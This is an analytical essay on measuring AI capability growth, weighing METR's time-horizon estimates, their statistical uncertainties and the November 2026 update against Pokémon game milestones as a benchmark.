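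*How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 forum post by the user shash42, doubts that the trend is very informative. The post argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a model that solves even one more task is almost bound to extend the exponential line. METR also tends to add a model when it expects the model to beat the previous best, and developers are working to improve their models on this kind of task. A few long tasks can indeed move a horizon a lot. But as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the logistic curve contains no release dates, so it can't determine how many months pass between doublings, and the chart would have gone flat if progress had stopped in 2024.

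### Too few long tasks

By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the models' time horizons precisely. METR calculates its error ranges by repeatedly resampling the tasks and runs at random and refitting the curve of success against task length. The task length at which a model's success rate drops to half is well within the range tested if the model fails most of the longer tasks. But if it passes most of them, that length is near or beyond the longest task, and a sample that leaves out a few failures can shift the estimate by many hours.

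Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% range of roughly 3 to 12 hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) preferred to look at the tasks themselves. Of 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. These counts are easier to interpret than a 12-hour horizon and don't depend on a fitted curve.

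In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. The suite had only five tasks that long, and METR has since warned on its page that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. The chart had saturated, as a list of Pokémon milestones does after a model beats the Champion, although the chart's failure is more gradual because the widening error range gives some warning.

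Cotra, who had joined METR by then, forecast in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours on this kind of task, if anyone could still measure it.

### The November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task suite has tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work.

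*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which means it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months.

The new figure fits the older ones reasonably well. Opus 4.5 appeared in November 2025 with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. If it doubled every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach about 37 hours by September 2026, when Astra was already in use. That doubling time, about 110 days, is between the 131 days METR had found for models since 2023 and the 89 days it had found for models since 2024. The update is good evidence that fast growth has continued, but it gives little reason to think growth has sped up further.

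If a working week is 40 hours, the best models' time horizon is also well above Cotra's January forecast and well below her March forecast. At the current pace, two more doublings would bring it to 167 hours in mid-2027, about three years earlier than METR first extrapolated.

All these figures depend on human completion times, most of which METR estimated. Even in Time Horizon 1.1, people had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* criticizes METR's data for listing the easy version of a task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. One such error has little effect among 228 tasks, but it has more when a few long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%.

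Cotra raises a different problem with very long tasks. A project that takes one person a month can usually be split into parts, so a large team would finish it sooner. Debugging one failing test can't be usefully split, because the person doing it has to hold the whole problem in mind. METR already doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. If most month-long projects are collections of shorter tasks, a model that is reliable at 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, and a longer horizon would add little. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A colleague at METR has suggested measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need instead.

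### Work that a program can't mark

Models did worse on the new tasks that call for judgment. In one, METR asked them to design tests of AI systems that its researchers could use, and staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that staff found none of them useful. Still, the designs have improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. The bar is apparently a minimum standard that a design can meet without being useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

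The most likely explanation is the way companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works best if a program can check the answer, as it often can in coding and mathematics. METR's older tasks are all scored automatically, so they closely resemble the tasks used in training. Kwa had said in January that to write an automatically scored task that doesn't overstate the models' abilities, METR has to make it more realistic than the ones AI companies train on.

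There are too few judgment tasks to show a trend. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The change from clearly below the bar to borderline above it is an improvement, but it can't be converted into hours or a doubling time.

In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data that OpenAI and Google had published. At 80% success, Naam found horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

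Those ratios are rough estimates. METR had not measured the models, so Naam estimated their METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Naam also used the 80% level, the weaker of METR's two figures. In addition, employees may assign work that is impossible or badly specified, whereas METR checks its tasks for both faults. OpenAI's own report supports the direction of the gap, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

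METR had warned of a gap from the start. Its March 2025 paper found that models did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that they did much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. The professionals METR times also have no prior experience with the specific task. A two-hour task is therefore about what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who knew the code well might need much less time.

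### Is the curve the right shape?

METR's formula treats every doubling of human time as an equal increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the formula's straight line with a spline, a curve whose steepness can vary, and fitted one spline for all the models.

The result is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task in METR's suite is only slightly harder for a model than a 2-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same height on METR's chart.

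Six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes are the most affected, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's 95% ranges. The flat stretch may also help explain why GPT-4's horizon fell so far when METR changed the suite. If the success rate hardly varies for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, a small change in the results can move the 50% point a long way.

For the strongest models, the spline and METR's type of curve nearly coincide, so the finding does little to undermine the recent part of the trend. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may be a good record of ability even where a horizon of "3 minutes" isn't literally the length of task a model can do.

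The analysis doesn't cover the week-long tasks of the November update. Difficulty could level off again or rise steeply between one day and one week, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the straight line continues. Until someone repeats the analysis on the new suite, a one-week horizon is less well founded than a two-hour one.

Moss (2026) argues in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and hard ones lower the success rate by more than easy ones raise it. For example, a model might pass a one-hour task of typical difficulty 80% of the time, but pass the easier half of one-hour tasks 97% of the time and the harder half 35% of the time. Its overall success rate on one-hour tasks would then be 66%, so its true 80% horizon would be shorter than an hour.

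The reasoning is correct, but METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, which should already account for much of this effect. Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model lets difficulty vary among tasks of equal length, yet for the strongest AI models it gives almost the same curve as the simple method, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold error. Moss adds that such an error would shift forecasts by no more than about a year, because it would lower all the horizons together.

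### Errors in the human times

METR treats the human time for each task as exact. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data without that assumption and tried several kinds of error:

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty about human times | Ranges for horizons widen by 14% |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
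| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Any of the variations tried | Doubling times change by less than 10% |

Doubling times change little when estimates of human task times are revised, because they depend on the ratios between horizons. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. Counting failed attempts raises the horizons because METR leaves out people who give up, and someone who gives up after six hours shows that the task can take longer than that.

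An error that grows with task length would change the measured doubling time, because it would affect the longest horizons most. ErnestScribbler suspects, but lacks the data to test, that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, whose fast times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. Recent models' horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than measured. Kwa reports a colleague's similar worry that METR may have misjudged the length of long tasks for which it has only estimates, and so misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

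It makes little sense to rank two models whose horizons differ by 10% or 20%. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but Kwa wrote that the true horizon could be 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate uncertainty ranges suggest, because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks.

### Screens and video

In 2025, METR used existing tests to compare horizons in software with those in other kinds of work. Horizons in mathematics were similar. For visual computer use, where a model works by looking at a screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' vision was poor. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have had a horizon of about one to three minutes on such tasks. Horizons in the other fields grew exponentially, as they had in software.

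The method worked less well for questions about videos. The time a person needed only weakly predicted whether a model would succeed, and METR concluded that the horizon wasn't a sound measure there. A question about a long video may be easy, while a model with poor vision may miss an object that a child can find in a short clip. Kwa reports a similar failure in SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs. The price of a job should roughly follow the hours of work, but it had no relation to the models' success.

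A critic writing in Transformer, a publication about AI, argues that similar trends in several fields do not confirm METR's result. Many of the human times in the other tests are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, and AI companies train heavily for all of these tests, so the same errors could affect every trend. This is a good reason not to count the fields as separate confirmations, but it is a weaker objection to the finding on visual tasks, since the guesses would have to be wrong by a factor of 40 or more, all in the same direction, to produce the gap.

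The 40- to 100-fold gap applies to models from 2025. Vision has improved since then, and nobody has published an equivalent comparison for models from late 2026.

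## What milestone counts can and cannot show beside time horizons

For most of 2025, the time horizons of Claude models rose while their badge count on Hershey's stream stayed at three. The table shows both, with horizons in minutes and 95% ranges in brackets. METR measured every Claude model from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 on its original task suite, but re-measured only some of them for Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026).

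| Model | Released | Furthest point in the story | Horizon, original suite | Horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Three badges | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No more than three badges | 75 (38 to 132) | |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Three badges | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No more than three badges | 114 (56 to 215) | |
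| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No more than three badges | 122 (59 to 252) | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Eight badges | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Eight badges | | 719 (about 320 to 3,960) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | Finished Red | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Finished Blue | 40 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Finished Crystal | | 237 |

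Between February and September 2025, Claude's time horizon rose from 56 minutes with 3.7 Sonnet to 122 with Sonnet 4.5, but no model won a fourth badge. Although the ranges for the two estimates overlap, the improvement was probably real. When METR repeated the measurement with new testing software, 3.7 Sonnet scored 59 minutes and Sonnet 4.5 scored 164. Opus 4.5 raised both measures sharply in November, and Claude went from three badges to a finished game within six months.

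The two measures didn't move together after that either. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon more than doubled but the furthest milestone stayed the same. Opus 4.7 then finished the game, but METR lists it among recent models without a published horizon, so nobody can check whether the win came with an unusually large gain on METR's tasks.

METR's 80% horizons fit the plateau better. On the original suite, they rose only from 15 minutes for 3.7 Sonnet to 21 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 and 27 minutes for Opus 4.5. But they are less certain because they depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

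In autumn 2025, a forum commenter took Sonnet 4.5's weak Pokémon play as a sign that its time horizon would be modest and that exponential growth in horizons was about to level off. METR's estimate for Sonnet 4.5 was lower than its estimate for GPT-5, which seemed to support both predictions. Two months later, METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was more than double the one for Sonnet 4.5, which showed that the commenter had been wrong about the trend, though right about Sonnet 4.5.

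The two measures can rank models from different companies in opposite orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, and METR later estimated the time horizon of a June version at about 40 minutes. Opus 4 had twice that horizon but was stuck at three badges. The obvious explanation is that Zhang's harness gave Gemini a map and a path-finder.

### Ten gates in a row

A story run is a sequence of gates, and a model that fails at one never reaches the rest. Suppose a game has ten gates, and a model has the same chance *p* of passing each one it reaches before the developer ends the run. Its chance of finishing is *p*¹⁰. On average it passes *p* + *p*² + … + *p*¹⁰ gates, because it can pass each gate only after passing all the earlier ones.

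| Chance at each gate | Chance of finishing | Gates passed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 3.6 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 5.9 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 7.6 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 9.5 |

A modest increase in the chance of passing each gate, from 0.80 to 0.95, makes the model more than five times as likely to finish.

If the fourth gate is impassable and the others stay as they were, the model can't pass more than three gates, however much it improves elsewhere. When its chance of passing each of the other gates rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the share of runs in which it passes three gates rises from 51% to 86%, but the best result on the chart is still three. If testers instead gave the model all ten gates as separate tasks, the same improvement would raise its average score from 72% to 86%. METR's tasks are separate in this way, so a model that fails one still attempts the other 227.

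Claude's record resembles the version with an impassable obstacle, since it stalled for long periods around Erika's gym and later in Victory Road. On METR's tasks, a model's repeated runs usually all pass or all fail, which also suggests that a given model almost always or almost never gets past many obstacles.

The example leaves out two features of the real game. A player can put off some obstacles and do others first, so one obstacle is less likely to block all progress. Several obstacles can also require the same skill. A model that can't see small details on the screen may fail at a tree, a key and a floor switch, so one improvement can get it past all three. Shared skills make the badge count even more uneven, with longer flat stretches and bigger jumps. Steady improvement in a model would produce the same pattern, so the steepness of a badge chart is a poor guide to the speed of progress.

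### How far apart two single runs must be

Most comparisons between models rest on one run each. To judge how much of the difference luck could explain, suppose that a model at an obstacle has the same small chance of getting past it at every step. Viewers described roughly this when Opus 4.5 wandered through Silph Co. until it happened to pick up the key. Under this assumption, the time a model spends at the obstacle follows an exponential distribution.

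If two equally good runs have waiting times *T*₁ and *T*₂, the chance that *T*₁ is more than *r* times *T*₂ is 1/(1 + *r*), so the chance that either is more than *r* times the other is 2/(1 + *r*). Two runs of the same model would therefore differ more than threefold at a single obstacle half the time. The chance falls to 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance, when *r* is 39.

Longer stretches of the game average out some of the luck. If a run has *k* equally hard obstacles, the ratio of two total times follows an F distribution with 2*k* and 2*k* degrees of freedom. For eight obstacles, a 2.8-fold difference is enough to meet the threshold. The next table applies these thresholds to ratios from the public runs.

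| Runs compared | Ratio of steps | Obstacles assumed | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, through Mt. Moon | About 20 | 1 | 39 |
| An earlier Claude run and Opus 4, to the third badge | 1.2 | 3 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, early part of Crystal | About 2 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's two runs of Blue | 2.9 | 8 | 2.8 |
| Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, to Victory Road | About 7 | 3 | 5.8 |
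| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, all of Crystal | 2.6 | 16 | 2.0 |

The Mt. Moon result is the most surprising, because two equally capable models would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The claim that Opus 4.5 was better there depends on other evidence, including 3.7 Sonnet's hundred or more failed entries in the spring of 2025.

Assuming eight equal obstacles is too generous for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, because Opus 4.5 spent about 70% of its run in two buildings. The effective number of obstacles is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of the run, which is about three for Opus 4.5's shares of steps (13%, 22%, 3%, 49% and 13%). The sevenfold difference is above the threshold for three obstacles, but not by much. The shares come from a single run and probably exaggerate how uneven the obstacles are, so the true threshold may be lower.

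The difference between the two runs of Blue just passes a significance test, and the difference between the two full runs of Crystal passes comfortably. But in both cases the harness changed along with the model or version, so the test can rule out luck as an explanation but can't show how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the harness.

In the Crystal race between the two Gemini models, the later part is much stronger evidence than the twofold early lead in the table, which could easily be luck. Gemini 3 Pro won 16 badges in 24,178 steps, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won four in probably 42,108 steps, or 64% of the two models' combined steps. If the models were equally good and every badge equally hard, each of the 20 badges would have a 64% chance of being won by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the chance of it winning four or fewer would be about one in 10,000. The true chance is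 higher because badges vary in difficulty and much of the delay came from one lighthouse, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher for luck to be a good explanation.

These thresholds all assume that waiting times are exponential. Even a perfect player needs a minimum number of steps to cross a cave, which rules out very short times and makes the thresholds too strict. Errors in a model's notes make them too lenient, because a model that has wrongly ruled out the right door becomes less likely to try it as time passes. People also tend to pick comparisons after noticing a large difference, which makes chance differences look more impressive than they are.

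The PokéAgent Challenge offers a rough check on the exponential model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's slowest run took 3.2 times as long as its fastest, with the same harness and a route of 15 milestones. Under the model, the slower of two runs over 15 equal obstacles would take more than about 2.1 times as long as the faster only 5% of the time. The slowest and fastest of several runs tend to differ more than two runs picked at random, but the result does not suggest that the model exaggerates the role of luck.

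If waiting times are exponential, a model needs about 1.6 times its average waiting time to have an 80% chance of passing a gate, and 3.0 times to have a 95% chance. Moving from 80% to 95% at each of the ten gates takes 1.9 times as long and raises the model's chance of finishing from 11% to 60%. A model that works 1.9 times as fast would get the same increase in the original time. When a stream is left running indefinitely, a first completion may therefore be due in large part to the extra time.

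### The measures compared

| | Pokémon milestones | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | The order of events | Human working time |
| Repetition | Usually one run | Typically six to eight attempts at each task |
| Harness | Often changes along with the model | METR picks one to suit each model |
| Memorised knowledge | Walkthroughs cover the whole game | About 15% of the tasks are public |
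| Human baseline | About 26 hours for the whole story | A time for each task, measured or estimated |
| Selective reporting | Developers choose which runs to publicise | METR skips some models |
| Saturation | When a model finishes the game | Above about 16 hours, before the November 2026 update |

Nguyen and Fithian propose a checklist for any scale that expresses a model's ability in outside units such as human time. Two of its criteria are that the unit predicts how hard a task is for a model and that an equal distance means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Human time, the unit of METR's scale, predicts difficulty well overall but poorly for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Position in Pokémon's story meets neither criterion, as Opus 4.5's uneven step counts show.

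A scale with units also lets people make forecasts and measure how far off they were. In January 2026, Cotra used the doubling time to forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The week-long tasks in METR's November update put the best models near that figure. The badge counts, three in February 2025 and three in September, gave forecasters no rate to extend.

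But a time horizon, unlike a badge count, can fall when a model does strictly better. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The real model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and removing them made it steeper. Reasonable alternative curves also change Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of about 1.5, and in March 2026 METR corrected an error that had raised recent horizons by as much as a fifth.

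Each model makes over a thousand attempts in total, which removes much of the luck from METR's time horizons and makes them far more repeatable than a Pokémon run. More attempts can't make up for a small or unusual set of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty, so a horizon may still depend on which tasks METR included. The resulting uncertainty ranges often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

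METR doesn't hold the harness fixed across models either, but its results seem less sensitive to the software. METR ran three models on its new suite with both its old and its new testing system, and their time horizons hardly changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's went from 56 minutes to 57, and o3's from 116 to 119. In Pokémon, Jev either finished the game or failed to leave the first town, depending on the software.

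The measures differ most on memorised knowledge. Of METR's 228 tasks, 34 are public, and METR can recalculate the 50% horizon without them. For most models this changes the horizon by 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of public machine-learning research tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.5 succeeded 0% to 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

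Excluding the public tasks reduces the estimated gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The time horizon rose 2.2-fold with those tasks included, but only about 1.4-fold without them, if Opus 4.5's figure barely changed. The sevenfold fall in steps on Pokémon Red also suggests an improvement, and it comes from a completely different kind of task. Neither measure gives a firm size for the gain, but together they make it hard to dismiss.

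No one can remove the publicly known parts of Pokémon Red, so Hu turned to a fan-made game. But secrecy also has a drawback, because outsiders can't examine most of METR's tasks to judge how hard they are, whereas anyone who played Pokémon as a child can judge the difficulty of Mt. Moon.

Narrow training could raise either a milestone count or a time horizon. A company could train a model on Pokémon, and *How to game the METR plot* argues that a company could lengthen a model's horizon by training it on cybersecurity contests. The post counts only six tasks of two to four hours in the original suite, most of them from such contests, and suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed them all because Anthropic was wary of teaching it hacking skills.

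The 26 hours people take to play Pokémon can't be meaningfully compared with task lengths on METR's scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the game with a time horizon of 40 minutes, probably because the game divides into short tasks. Players keep their badges, doors stay open, and a defeated team can try again. If an obstacle takes a person half an hour and a model has an even chance of passing it on each attempt, the model needs two attempts on average. METR chooses tasks that people can't easily split up in this way, and it limits the tokens and time for each attempt.

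METR's human times are also noisy. By METR's analysis, 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The times for the longest tasks are probably overestimates, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. When METR capped task times at eight hours, recent horizons fell by 10% to 15%.

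METR has a clearer rule for publishing results than the developers have. It publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. It also warns that its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited staff and prioritizes risk assessments. A model's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence of how it would have scored. Anthropic, by contrast, didn't update its Pokémon chart for Opus 4.

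Both measures are now too easy to separate the strongest models. The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes capabilities as improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. When METR changed its task suite in January, it re-measured 14 of its 33 models, so the old and new series overlap. People who follow the Pokémon runs mostly moved on to harder games without testing the older models on them.

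Games have a large advantage because they test abilities that METR's software-heavy suite mostly leaves out. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Mertens and colleagues, who found that the time a task takes humans only weakly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically useful tasks. A long horizon in software is therefore a limited guide to other work. Pokémon requires a model to read a screen, find its way, and rely on its own notes for weeks. In the Cinnabar Mansion, a false note misled a model for thousands of steps, and no METR attempt lasts long enough for that to happen. Claude's flat badge count in 2025 summarized its progress poorly, but it reflected a weakness in vision that the software horizons did not show.

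The open-ended tasks in the November update narrow this gap a little. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the change and wasn't surprised that models do worse on these tasks. The tasks test judgment about research, so games remain one of the few long public tests of vision and memory.

### What each kind of result supports

A first completion shows that a model and its harness can finish the game, but not how reliably. A model that finishes only 5% of its runs still has a 1 in 20 chance of finishing its first, and a completion is even weaker evidence of reliability if the developer publicises only the successes. A completion does refute claims that no such system could finish the game, and it settles predictions about when one would.

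A stall by itself shows only that at least one obstacle is too hard for the system in the time allowed. Viewers can sometimes identify the obstacle and the missing skill, as they did with Erika's tree, and that diagnosis is often more useful than the badge count. But a stall gives no information about later obstacles, and several models stalling in the same place doesn't mean that progress has stopped.

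When the harness changes between models, as on Hershey's stream, milestones show how the whole system improves. They can support a claim about the models themselves only if the change in speed is very large, as between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, or if none of the harness changes affects the obstacle in question. Small differences in steps or a single extra badge don't justify any ranking.

When a newer model succeeds with less help than earlier models had, as Fable 5 did on FireRed, a more generous harness can't be the reason. Luck and memorised walkthroughs remain possible explanations.

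A race in one harness, like Zhang's on Crystal, compares two models directly, but a single race gives a poor estimate of the gap between them. Unless the margin is huge, the models have to race several times. If they were equally good, the chance of one or the other winning all six races would be about 3%. Six straight wins would therefore show which model is better at that game in that harness, with no assumption about waiting times, and the spread of the results would give a usable estimate of its lead.
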